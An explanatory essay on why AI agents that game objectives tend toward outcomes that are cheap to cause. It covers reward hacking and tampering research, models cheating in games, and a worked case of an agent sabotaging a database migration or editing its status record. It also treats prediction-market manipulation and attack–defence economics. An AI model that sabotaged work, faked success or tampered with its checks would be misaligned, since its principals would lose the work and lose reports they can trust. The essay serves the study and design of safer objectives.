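# Why AI agents gaming an objective tend to push toward outcomes that are easier to cause

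## Agents that can affect how their own target is decided

An AI agent is a program that works towards an objective by taking actions. It runs commands, edits files and sends messages, and chooses each next step based on the results. An agent may also have access to the job's schedule, the tests that judge its work and the page where the result is recorded, although people who set objectives often picture the measurement of success as separate from the agent. Doing the work is then only one of several ways to earn the reward, and the others may take less effort. AI safety researchers study such behaviour as reward hacking. A narrower question is which of the available ways an agent will tend to choose, and whether the easy ones tend to involve making things fail.

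People who work to a measured target face the same situation. The German broadcaster DW reported that only 55% of long-distance trains run by Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned operator, were on time in autumn 2025. The company officially counts a train as on time if it arrives less than six minutes late. Suppose the railway's owner promises a manager a bonus if the figure reaches 70%. The owner is the *principal*, the person or body that sets the objective and cares about the real outcome, which here is passengers arriving on schedule. The *objective* is the rule that turns results into reward, here the bonus scheme. The *target* is the event or quantity that the objective refers to, here 70% of trains on time. *Resolution* is the step at which someone or something decides whether the target was met. Here, a statistician divides the number of punctual trains by the number of trains that count.

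The punctuality rating then depends on which trains count. According to NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025), the magazine Der Spiegel reported that upper management at Deutsche Bahn had allegedly approved cancelling long-distance trains to raise the rating, because cancelled trains do not enter the statistics. If 55 of 100 trains are on time and a manager cancels 22 of the 45 late ones, the rating rises from 55% to just over 70% (55 of 78). Nobody arrives any earlier, and passengers on the 22 cancelled trains have to find another way to travel. In one of the magazine's examples, which Logan repeats in *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*, the company cancelled the ICE 616 from Munich to Hamburg on 16 September and gave "short-notice staff shortages" as the reason. Deutsche Bahn denies embellishing its data, and told NPR that the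 magazine had relied on chat messages between dispatchers. Whether anyone did this is disputed, but the temptation is easy to see, because a manager can cancel a late train simply by deciding to, without the working track and staff needed to make it punctual.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the objective's author did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm earned reward based on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly difficult. The arm instead learned to flip the red block over, which put the bottom face on top.

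Calling this a hack relies on a shared sense of what the designers meant. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition. They start from two reward functions: the true reward, which captures what the principal cares about, and a proxy, which supplies the agent's actual score. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The proxy is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In symbols, with J for the expected total reward of a policy, there are two policies π and π′ such that

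J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. An incomplete objective can therefore be harmless, but it is hard to tell by looking which ones are.

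The result is much bleaker for agents that may randomise freely among their actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Almost any real objective fails that test. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no training process would find the policies that the two rewards rank differently. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also leaves out effort, so a policy that exploits the proxy counts the same whether it takes one keystroke or a year of planning. Predicting which hack an agent will use, if any, requires taking effort into account.

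### Changing the world and changing the record

An agent can raise its score by changing the part of the world that the target describes, or by changing the record used to decide whether the target was met. The Lego arm changed the world, because it really did turn the block over. Cancelling a train also changes the world, and the statistics are still accurate for the trains that ran. A dispatcher who entered a false arrival time would change only the record, and the train would be just as late.

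*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines *reward tampering* as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. Its main example is a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, and not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles, and each step flips the value of rocks or of diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent scores highest by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything. In another version, certain tiles add fake diamonds to what the agent and the reward function see, like little pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent scores highest by filling the view with fakes and walking to the goal area, which leaves the reward function intact but gives it false input. The paper also describes a hypothetical self-driving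 car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving.

Researchers disagree about whether tampering is a form of reward hacking. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from gaming a badly written reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary somewhat imprecise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also classifies it as hacking, at the "environment level", alongside rewriting tests and exploiting logs. Under either classification, the distinction affects the remedy. Counting every cancelled train as late would stop a dispatcher from gaming the target through cancellations, but no definition of "on time" would stop one who can edit the recorded arrival times.

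Designers often overlook tampering because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, they commonly assume that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. That is true in a sealed simulator, but in the real world the specification has a physical form, such as code on a computer or preferences in somebody's head, and an agent may be able to affect it.

*Faked success* means getting a target counted as met without doing the work it stands for. An agent can do this by changing the world, like the manager who cancels late trains, or by changing the record, like the dispatcher with the false arrival times.

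### Objectives that pay for one outcome and objectives that pay for either

The railway bonus is a *fixed-side objective*, which pays for one named outcome only. An *either-side objective* pays for whichever outcome the agent backed, as a bet does when the bettor's chosen side comes up, whether that side is a success or a failure. An either-side objective can therefore reward *sabotage*, which means causing a failure in order to gain from it.

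Economists encountered this problem in companies that let employees bet on the company's own projects. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. One contract pays 1 if it does, and another pays 1 if it does not. The traders work at the company, so each can spend effort to raise or lower the chance of success. In the model, a trader raises it when holding more success contracts than failure contracts, and lowers it when holding fewer. Optimists therefore help the project and pessimists hinder it. Some of their effort is wasted because it cancels out, but it usually does not cancel completely, so the market changes the probability it was supposed to measure.

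Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that a push of a given size takes the same effort in either direction, or c(−m) = c(m) in their notation. Under this assumption, if two traders are equally averse to risk, the one whose estimate is nearer to one half pushes harder, because the same effort moves the probability further there. The model therefore has no built-in bias toward failure. But if delaying a project by some amount takes less effort than speeding it up by the same amount, the pessimist gains an advantage unrelated to beliefs.

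Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that an in-house market on whether a product will be released successfully may encourage sabotage. More generally, Chakraborty and Das argue in *Trading On A Rigged Game* that running a market can change the incentives of the people who produce the outcome. Paying for forecasts without a market can also reward a forecaster for either outcome, even under a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a forecaster earns most, on average, by reporting what it believes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this guarantee assumes the prediction cannot influence the outcome.

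### The claim and its conditions

The claim is that when several results earn the same reward, an agent that can influence how its target is decided has a reason to bring about the one that takes the least effort, time and risk overall, including the risk of getting caught. Blocking a piece of work is often easier than completing it, so a carelessly written objective can reward the agent for blocking the work.

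An agent can cause harm without wanting to. For example, an agent that holds up a project may be indifferent to the project and have found that delaying it was the shorter way to the reward. The agent also doesn't need to compare its options deliberately. Training by trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the agent is likely to find a behaviour that takes few steps before one that takes many.

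The claim holds only under certain conditions, two of which come from Everitt and colleagues. In their analysis, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, meaning a goal that serves as a means to reward, if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. An agent rewarded only when a project succeeds therefore gains nothing by wrecking the project, however easy that is. If such an agent departs from honest work at all, the easy option is to fake success. Sabotage becomes attractive only where some part of the objective rewards failure, so the claim does not predict that agents in general drift towards destruction. The claim also requires that the available routes differ in difficulty and that the agent's behaviour respond to the difference.

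There is fairly direct evidence that how often current models cheat depends on the difficulty of both the honest task and the cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games and a mock file system containing planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file with the solution. They made the honest task harder in steps, cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and raising the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from three to seven. For most of the five models and most of the games, cheating rose steadily with difficulty. In a separate experiment, they kept Wordle's difficulty the same and made the cheat harder, and cheating fell. They did this by moving the solution from a file whose location was given in the prompt to an encrypted file in a crowded directory tree. Two of the models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5,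 read the file every time when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they would have had to look for it.

Effort may not fully explain this result. A prompt that gives a file's location may look like an invitation to open it, and models leave a well-hidden file unread partly because they never learn that it exists. Instructions also matter. When the prompt forbade hacks, the models cheated less, though still sometimes, even though the work involved was the same. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated *less* under that pressure, which would be unexpected if they simply weighed reward against effort. Across the full set of 21 games, twelve models cheated in only 17.2% of runs on average.

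In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use the same idea to detect hacking. They assume that a model hacks when using the loophole is easier than solving the task, so a hacking model should need less reasoning to earn the reward. They trained models on mathematics problems whose ID numbers gave away the answers, then cut off the written reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. A model that relied on the leaked answer could earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, even when the full text read like an honest solution. In one such test, the method came close to a perfect detection score of 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off near 0.7.

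In the mathematics problems and the single-player games, models received reward only for a right answer or a win. The results are therefore evidence about faked success, and they don't show whether models would also commit sabotage if an objective rewarded it.

### A migration due on Friday

One invented case can illustrate all of these possibilities. A company is moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. The head of engineering, who is the principal, wants the staff to be able to work in the new system on Monday morning. The target is "the migration is finished by Friday". At five o'clock on Friday, a script reads a status record, which contains either "finished" or "unfinished", and that reading decides whether the target counts as met. If nobody interferes, the engineers have a 0.7 probability of finishing on time.

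The company also has an AI agent with roughly an engineer's access, which can act in three ways. It can raise the chance above 0.7 by helping, for instance by repairing the conversion jobs that keep crashing. It can lower the chance below 0.7 by getting in the way, such as by locking a table that the copying process needs. Or it can edit the status record, which changes what the script finds on Friday but not the database itself. The agent could make the record show "finished" when the database is only half copied, or "unfinished" when the copy is complete.

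Under a fixed-side objective that rewards the agent when the target resolves as finished, the agent can gain by helping or by writing "finished" into the record, but not by hindering. Suppose instead that on Monday the company asks the agent to forecast whether the migration will make the deadline, and rewards it for being right. Under this either-side objective, the agent can predict that the work will be late and then lock the table to delay it. On Friday the head of engineering would see an unfinished migration and an accurate forecast, and might well trust the agent's next forecast more.

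## How an agent chooses which outcome to bring about

In the migration example, the forecasting agent has four plans to choose from. It can call success or failure on Monday, and after either call it can leave the work alone or force the result it called. Comparing the plans takes four numbers:

- p, the chance that the migration finishes by Friday if the agent does nothing
- R, the payment for a correct call
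- c_S, the cost to the agent of making success certain
- c_F, the cost to the agent of making failure certain

Suppose an agent receives R for correctly predicting success or failure, and success has probability p if the agent does not intervene. Without intervening, it earns pR on average if it predicted success and (1 − p)R if it predicted failure. If it forces the outcome it predicted, it earns R minus the effort, time and risk involved, measured on the same scale as the payment.

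Suppose a correct prediction earns 100 points and p is 0.7, as before. The agent can force success by repairing all the conversion jobs, which takes effort equivalent to 40 points, or force failure by locking one table, which takes effort equivalent to 2 points.

| Plan | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Call success, do nothing | 70 |
| Call failure, do nothing | 30 |
| Call success and force it | 60 |
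| Call failure and force it | 98 |

The agent predicts that the migration will fail and locks the table. If it had no way to hinder the work, it would do nothing, because making success certain adds only 30 to its average earnings and costs 40. None of the four figures includes the head of engineering's loss on Monday morning, because the objective does not charge the agent for it. A large enough bonus for a finished migration would lead the agent to make success certain instead.

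Which result the agent prefers to force depends only on the two costs. Either forced call earns R, so the cheaper one wins by c_S − c_F, which is 38 here, whatever the payment and the starting chance. The result that costs less to bring about is the *cheap direction*. Whether forcing it beats doing nothing depends on how uncertain the result was to begin with. An idle agent backs the likelier result, so forcing pays only if

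cost < R × min(p, 1 − p),

where min(p, 1 − p) is the chance of the less likely result. In the example the limit is 30.

Paying more for accuracy does not help the company. If it doubles the payment to 200, the agent earns an average of 140 by predicting success and doing nothing, 160 by forcing success and 198 by forcing failure. Helping now earns more than doing nothing, but sabotage still earns 38 more than helping. Making the migration safer does help, because once it has more than a 98% chance of finishing, the agent earns more than 98 at the original payment of 100 by predicting success and doing nothing, so it leaves the table alone.

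The risk of getting caught can have the same effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineer traces the lock to the agent, and the agent then loses 300. Sabotage now reduces the agent's reward by an average of 32 instead of 2, leaving it with 68, and calling success and doing nothing becomes the best plan. This works only if the loss counts in whatever the agent is maximising, so a fine that the company records in a ledger but never subtracts from the agent's reward would not change the agent's choice.

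So far the agent has had complete control over the result, but an agent with less control may behave quite differently. Suppose the chance of success is 70%, and the agent can move it by only 20 percentage points in either direction. If it predicts success and helps, it earns 90 before costs. If it predicts failure and hinders, it earns 50. It would have to push the chance of success below 30% before predicting failure could earn more than the 70 it would get by predicting success and doing nothing. A weak agent therefore tends to reinforce whatever was already likely, and only a strong one gains by wrecking a project that was likely to succeed. Under the same objective, an agent might help the migration along if it had narrow permissions but lock the table if it had an engineer's.

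The agent may not even need access to the database. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an agent that only gives its principal predictions about the available actions, and notes that optimising for accuracy gives the agent an incentive to steer the principal towards more predictable actions. In the migration, the agent could persuade the head of engineering to postpone the work until the following week, which would make "unfinished by Friday" a very safe prediction.

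### When the cheap direction is a bad one

If the company paid 100 only for a finished migration, locking the table would cost the agent 2 and earn it nothing. The difference in cost becomes dangerous only when the objective makes a failure profitable for the agent, which can happen in four ways.

The Monday forecast does it openly, as any either-side objective does, because the agent picks its side.

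A target can also be the absence of something. Suppose the company pays 100 if the migration loses no customer records by Friday. The agent could inspect every conversion job, which is laborious, or it could lock the table so that no records move and the migration cannot lose any. Stopping the work is the easiest way to earn the payment, even though this is a fixed-side objective and the agent never bets against anyone.

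An agent can also gain from sabotage when its score depends on how it does relative to a rival. Suppose two agents each move half of the database, and the company pays 100 to whichever finishes first. Each agent then gains as much by delaying its rival as by speeding up its own work. Since a lock costs 2 and repairs cost 40, each has a reason to spend the week obstructing the other, and the company may end up with neither half moved.

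Even when the target is success, an agent can game it if the agent can break the check. Suppose a script compares the two databases on Friday, and the company counts the migration as finished unless the script reports a mismatch. The agent can fake success by crashing the script, so that it reports no mismatch, and leaving the migration as it was.

The easier outcome to cause can also be harmless. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) mentions the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange who, on an earnings call, read aloud the entire list of words that people had bet the executive would use. Saying the words took a few seconds and hurt only the people who had bet against them. If a stalled migration needs only one restart command, success is also the easier outcome to cause.

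### What the price adds

In a betting market, the reward for being right also depends on the price. Traders buy tickets that pay $1 if a given result occurs, and a ticket's price roughly matches the probability traders assign to that result. Tickets on an unlikely result are therefore cheap, and a trader who can make that result happen earns a large multiple of the stake. This incentive is separate from how easy each result is to cause, and the two can favor different results.

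Suppose a bicycle rack stands unbolted in a park, and people can bet on whether it will be stolen. Each winning ticket pays $1. On an ordinary day there is a 1% chance that somebody steals the rack, so a "stolen" ticket sells for $0.01 and a "not stolen" ticket for $0.99. Stealing the rack costs a thief $1,000, counting labour and legal risk. Each "stolen" ticket earns the thief a profit of $0.99, so the theft breaks even at about 1,010 tickets (1,000 ÷ 0.99), which cost about $10 in total. A thief who holds more tickets than that can profit from stealing the rack, even if nobody has any use for it.

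A trader can also make money by protecting the rack. Suppose a bolt costs $20. A trader who buys 2,000 "not stolen" tickets for $1,980 gains $20 if the rack stays put, which just covers the bolt. A trader who buys 2,000 "stolen" tickets for $20 gains $1,980 if the rack disappears, and keeps $980 after paying $1,000 for the theft. Theft is the better plan, even though it costs fifty times as much as bolting, because "stolen" tickets are so much cheaper.

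The agent can shift toward the easier outcome when price and cost both favor it. Let q be the price of a success ticket, and suppose the agent buys n tickets on one outcome and then forces that outcome. It earns n(1 − q) − c_S by forcing success and nq − c_F by forcing failure. The table compares holding 100 tickets with receiving a flat payment of 100 for a correct call. It keeps c_S and c_F at 40 and 2 and assumes that the price equals the starting chance of success.

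| Starting chance of success | Reward | Do nothing (best call) | Force success | Force failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Flat payment | 70 | 60 | 98 |
| 0.7 | 100 tickets | 0 | −10 | 68 |
| 0.1 | Flat payment | 90 | 60 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 100 tickets | 0 | 50 | 8 |

When the migration is likely to finish on time, price and cost both favour sabotage. When it is likely to miss the deadline, price favours rescue but cost still favours sabotage. Under the flat payment, the agent then ensures failure, while in the market it rescues the migration, although the rescue costs twenty times as much as the lock. Saving a nearly hopeless migration would probably cost more than 40, but rescue remains the better plan at any cost below 82. The agent switches from sabotage to rescue when the price of success falls below $0.31 with 100 tickets, or about $0.48 with 1,000, because the gain from a favourable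 price grows with the number of tickets while the costs stay the same.

The two kinds of reward also create different incentives when a result is nearly certain. Under a flat payment, an idle agent can already expect almost the full amount, so it has little to gain by interfering. At a fair market price, an idle trader earns nothing on average, and a nearly certain result is the most profitable one to prevent, if the trader has the means.

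That proviso matters because long odds often mean that a result is very hard to bring about, in which case the cheap tickets are no bargain for a manipulator. But traders may also price a result at one cent because nobody has had a reason to cause it, as with the rack. A market is most vulnerable to manipulation in this second case, because the cheap tickets give someone a reason to cause the result.

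Markets can lead traders to push against the expected result even when both directions are equally easy to push. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of a company market on a project deadline, two equally cautious traders who disagree about the project push it, on balance, towards success when the price of success is below one half and towards failure when it is above. This happens because the trader whose estimate is nearer to one half pushes harder, not because the tickets are cheap. That trader is the optimist when the price is low and the pessimist when it is high. Their combined push narrows the odds but never moves the price past one half, so it doesn't change which outcome is the favourite.

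### Whether other traders can price it in

One objection is that the other traders can do this arithmetic too. If 2,000 "stolen" tickets would pay for a theft, nobody should sell that many for a cent each.

The objection works well against people who try to move a price without influencing the event. Macey and Enriques call this strategy "ordinarily expensive and self-defeating", because manipulators have to buy at prices they believe are wrong, and better-informed traders profit from the correction. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), Robin Hanson argues that manipulators usually make prices more accurate. They lose money on average, like any other trader who acts without information, and the prospect of winning that money attracts people who find out the truth.

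Sabotage is different because the saboteur changes the event to fit the bet. If the agent has bought failure tickets and locked the table, a trader who investigates the migration carefully will find that it will be late and will buy failure tickets too, so there is no mistake in the price for anyone to correct.

Suspicious sellers can still charge more in advance. Buying every ticket and stealing the rack stops being profitable at $0.50 per ticket if 2,000 are on offer, and at $0.90 if 10,000 are. But a price of $0.50 on a rack that used to face a 1% risk is accurate only if somebody now steals it about half the time. If thefts are rarer than that, sellers compete to offer the overpriced tickets for less, and the theft becomes worthwhile again. A high price also doesn't deter someone who already holds tickets. A person with 2,000 of them gains $1,980 on average by stealing the rack, whatever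 the tickets originally cost, and the theft still costs $1,000.

Foresight helps somewhat. When traders expect a theft, "not stolen" tickets become cheap, and someone may profit by buying many of them and bolting the rack down. The market might then finance both a thief and a guard on the same night, even though the rack was fairly safe before the market opened.

A price can even be a perfect forecast and still contain little information. Chakraborty and Das analyse a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each receive a private hint about the true state of affairs, trade one after the other, and then each cast a vote. The average vote decides what the market pays. If Bob is likely to trade, Alice moves the price only part of the way towards one end of its range, for example from 0.5 to 0.2 under a common scoring formula. That leaves enough profit for Bob to move it to zero, and both then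 vote for zero. The final price matches the outcome exactly, but Bob has ignored his hint. The players can coordinate because they both foresee everything in this game.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) provides evidence from a real market in which professionals had good reason to expect manipulation. It studies a contract on the betting site Polymarket that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price ended a five-minute window no lower than it began. A trader could buy the contract and then trade Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to push the price up to the level needed for the payout. In the paper's model, the dealers who quote Bitcoin prices know this may happen, so they react less to late orders. The manipulator therefore pushes the price only some of the time, but still makes a profit. The dealers' caution hurts ordinary buyers of the contract, because the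 dealers cannot tell them from manipulators and the closing price tilts against whichever side they bought.

To look for this, Dai and colleagues picked out the tenth of windows with the heaviest net trading in the final ten seconds, relative to each window's usual level. When that trading went against a side that the market gave at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Heavy trading moves prices whatever its motive, so this figure alone does not prove manipulation. Stronger evidence is that the late surge appeared when the contract launched, and that part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which real news would not cause. The surge was strongest in windows that were close to even, where a small push could decide the result, so the cost of changing the result seems to have mattered at least as much as the price of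 the tickets.

Over two months, retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect windows, and 821 accounts gained $8.2 million. Dai and colleagues identified those accounts by their profits, so the group may include some lucky traders. The pattern persisted through months of trading by people who could see the problem. A change to the resolution rule largely removed it in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. From the middle of that month, the average covered the final 60 seconds.

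Another reply is that such incentives are common and rarely lead to harm. *What are prediction markets?* describes the "assassination market objection", the worry that a market on somebody's death rewards a killer. It notes that defenders point to ordinary financial markets, which offer similar rewards and see little such crime. Hanson makes the same case in *Market Sabotage is Rare*, but says the risk becomes substantial for events that are far easier to influence than a company's value. In terms of the model, financial sabotage is rare partly because it is so difficult. Macey and Enriques add that narrower events are easier to influence. Hardly anyone can control a team's record over a season, but a single player may be able to decide the first penalty. An agent that can lock a table in a database it already has access to is in a position much more like that player's.

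The company in the migration example also has no other traders to raise the price of "failure" when it becomes clear what the agent can do. It promised the agent a flat 100 for a correct call, so the head of engineering would have to foresee the sabotage alone, before setting the payment.

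## Why breaking is usually cheaper than building, and when it is not

In the migration example, the agent could force success with 40 units of effort or force failure with 2. The figures are invented, but failure is often easier to force in real projects too, mainly because most things people build work only if all their parts do.

Suppose the migration consists of 100 conversion jobs, and the staff can use the new database only if every job succeeds. Each job works 99% of the time, independently of the others, so the chance that all 100 work is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Engineers call a system that needs every part to work a *series* system. If it has n independent parts and each works with probability p, the whole works with probability p^n. For the migration to succeed 90% of the time, each job could fail at most about once in 950 runs.

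Costs follow the same pattern. Someone who wants the migration to succeed has to make every job work, while someone who wants it to fail can pick whichever job is easiest to stop. If b_i is the cost of making job i work and d_i is the cost of stopping it, then

c_S = b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n

c_F = the smallest of d_1, d_2, …, d_n

Repairing one job takes 0.4 points, so repairing all 100 takes 40. Locking a table takes 2 points, five times as much as repairing one job but a twentieth as much as repairing all of them. Breaking can therefore take fewer points overall even when each part is harder to break than to fix. The gap also widens as the project grows. A migration with 1,000 such jobs would take 400 points to secure, and the extra jobs could only make failure easier to cause, because one of them might be easier to stop than any of the first 100.

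Breaking is also easier because there are usually far more broken arrangements than working ones. If dependencies between ten tables allow only one copying order, the other 3,628,799 orders fail. An agent learning by random trial and error will therefore cause many failures before its first success. If the objective rewards those failures, training can start to reinforce them early.

Damage is also often hard to undo. Deleting a table takes one command, but rebuilding it without a backup may take weeks or be impossible. Even damage that is easy to repair can decide the outcome if it happens just before a deadline. If the agent locks a table at 4:55 on Friday, an engineer may need only ten minutes to clear the lock, but by then the script has read "unfinished". Engineers would have three days to notice the same lock if the agent placed it on Tuesday.

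Finally, an agent can sometimes cause failure by doing nothing, which takes no effort. If the company had given the whole migration to the agent, the agent could have made it fail by never starting, which would also have looked less suspicious than a lock. But inaction leads to failure only when success depends on someone's effort. A scheduled nightly backup succeeds if everyone leaves it alone, and stopping it takes work.

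### One attacker against a large testing team

People who defend computers have faced this imbalance for decades. The security engineer Ross Anderson illustrated it with a numerical example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a part-time attacker who wants to break into an army's computer, and an army official who tries to find the same bugs first. The software has 1 million bugs, and each one shows up on average once in 1 billion hours of testing. The attacker can test for 1,000 hours a year. The official has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together provide 10 million hours of testing a year.

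With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average. The attacker finds about one bug a year and the official finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the official has about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which is ten times too high for his inputs. The corrected figures strengthen his point, because the official has 10,000 times as many hours as the attacker and still has about a 99% chance of missing the attacker's bug.

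More time doesn't help the official much. After ten years, the attacker has found about ten bugs and the official has found roughly a tenth of all the bugs in the software, so the official probably knows only one of the attacker's ten. Anderson adds that by then Microsoft, which makes the software, would be ignoring the official's flood of reports.

Anderson considers several ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs 100 volunteers, or a grey market for swapping discoveries, but the official is still just as unlikely to know about any particular bug. A single fix might remove many bugs at once. For example, if half of the security bugs are of one type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) might eliminate that half. Or designers could make the security-critical part so small that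 testers can find all its bugs. Anderson doubts that software companies would do this, because it would make life harder for the developers they want to attract.

The calculation assumes that any one bug is enough for the attacker and that different testers find different bugs. If either assumption fails, the defender does better.

### When the weakest contributor decides

Anderson's official runs the whole defence, but a system's safety often depends on many people who each decide how much effort to make. A *weakest link* is a part whose failure alone makes the whole fail. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) compared groups that get only as much protection as their smallest contributor provides with groups where contributions add up or only the largest counts.

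Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with a city wall. In the first, safety depends on the total work everyone puts into the wall. In the second, attackers climb over at the lowest point, so safety depends on the height of that section. In the third, the city has several walls, and safety depends on the highest one.

In Varian's model, each person compares the cost of effort with the benefit of a working system. When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work, and the others do nothing. When it depends on the weakest link, nobody gains by making more effort than the person who makes the least, so the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level for everyone. If people value the system equally but differ in their costs, adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable,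 because a newcomer may be able to do the work at a lower cost. Adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have the highest cost.

Hirshleifer showed that people fall short of the ideal level of effort least in weakest-link systems, more when contributions add up, and most when only the best contribution counts. A person whose section decides the height of the wall can't leave the work to somebody else. Varian finds that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, each person in a weakest-link system chooses the level of effort that is best for the group. The danger comes from a contributor who is unusually reluctant or who wants the system to fail, as an agent with a bet on failure does. The diligence of the other 99 contributors doesn't make up for such a contributor.

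Varian also adds an attacker to the model, and the side with the cheaper task doesn't always win. Each unit of attack cancels one unit of defence, and the side with the lower ratio of unit cost to the value of its preferred outcome wins. Suppose a unit of defence costs 10 and a working system is worth 1,000 to the defender, while a unit of attack costs 2 and a failure is worth 100 to the attacker. The defender's ratio is 0.01 and the attacker's is 0.02, so the attacker gives up. Attack costs a fifth as much per unit, but the defender has ten times as much at stake. This model is more favourable to defenders than Anderson's, in which thousands of hours of defence don't cancel one hour of attack, but it shows why cost alone can't predict sabotage.

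### Spare copies and long attacks

When a system needs only one working part, breaking it is harder than building it, because every part must fail. Engineers call this a *parallel* system. A company that keeps three copies of its database, each with an independent 10% chance of being lost, has a 0.1% chance of losing them all. The table compares the two designs for n parts that each work with probability p.

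| | Every part must work (series) | One working part is enough (parallel) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | p^n | 1 − (1 − p)^n |
| Cost of making success certain | Sum over all parts | Cheapest single part |
| Cost of making failure certain | Cheapest single part | Sum over all parts |

Spare copies protect much better against accidents than against sabotage. Each extra copy of the database divides the chance of accidental loss by ten, but a saboteur has to make only one more deletion. Suppose the company ran two separate migrations, either of which would be enough. If an agent could stop each one with a lock that takes 2 units of effort, it would need 4 units to stop both. The company would have to run 20 parallel migrations before stopping them all took 40 units.

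Copies may also share a weakness. If one administrator's password can delete all three databases, a saboteur needs only that password. People can be a shared weakness too. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that when an organisation assigns two or more people to a key task that any of them could do alone, the system can become less reliable because they rely on each other to do the work.

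Breaking something can itself be a long project in which every step has to work. An attacker who wants a company's customer records may have to get into the network, gain administrator rights, find the right machine and copy the data without setting off an alarm. If an attack has ten stages and the attacker has an 80% chance of getting through each one, the whole attack succeeds only about 11% of the time. The defender has an advantage because stopping any one stage stops the attack. That advantage shrinks if the attacker can retry failed stages undetected, so defenders also need to notice failed attempts.

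AI is weakening this protection. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. At that point, Anthropic had released the model only to selected partners. An attacker with a 99% chance of getting through each of ten stages succeeds about 90% of the time, so a modest improvement at each stage can make a long attack practical. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication and detailed logs, which still help when a flaw hasn't been fixed.

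### What happens when both sides spend more

Scholars of war and computer security call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence–defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for the amount of damage, the temptation to attack first or the difficulty of an operation, and suggests that asking which side the balance favours overall may not be very useful. For an agent choosing which outcome to force, the relevant meaning is the resources each side needs, which can change with the scale of the effort.

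Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a race to find software flaws. There are N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them, the defender makes enough effort to find D, and neither can find more than N. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of usable flaws is

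A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once half the flaws have been found, it helps the defender, who has fewer left to find. Anderson's official has found only 1% of the bugs after a year, so more effort on both sides would still help the attacker. At 10,000,000 hours a year, the official would need about 230 years to find 90% of them.

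Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along an entire border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go around the half-wall. France's fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War relied on that gap. Historians think cost was a significant reason France left the gap, so France might have been safer if both countries had doubled their spending.

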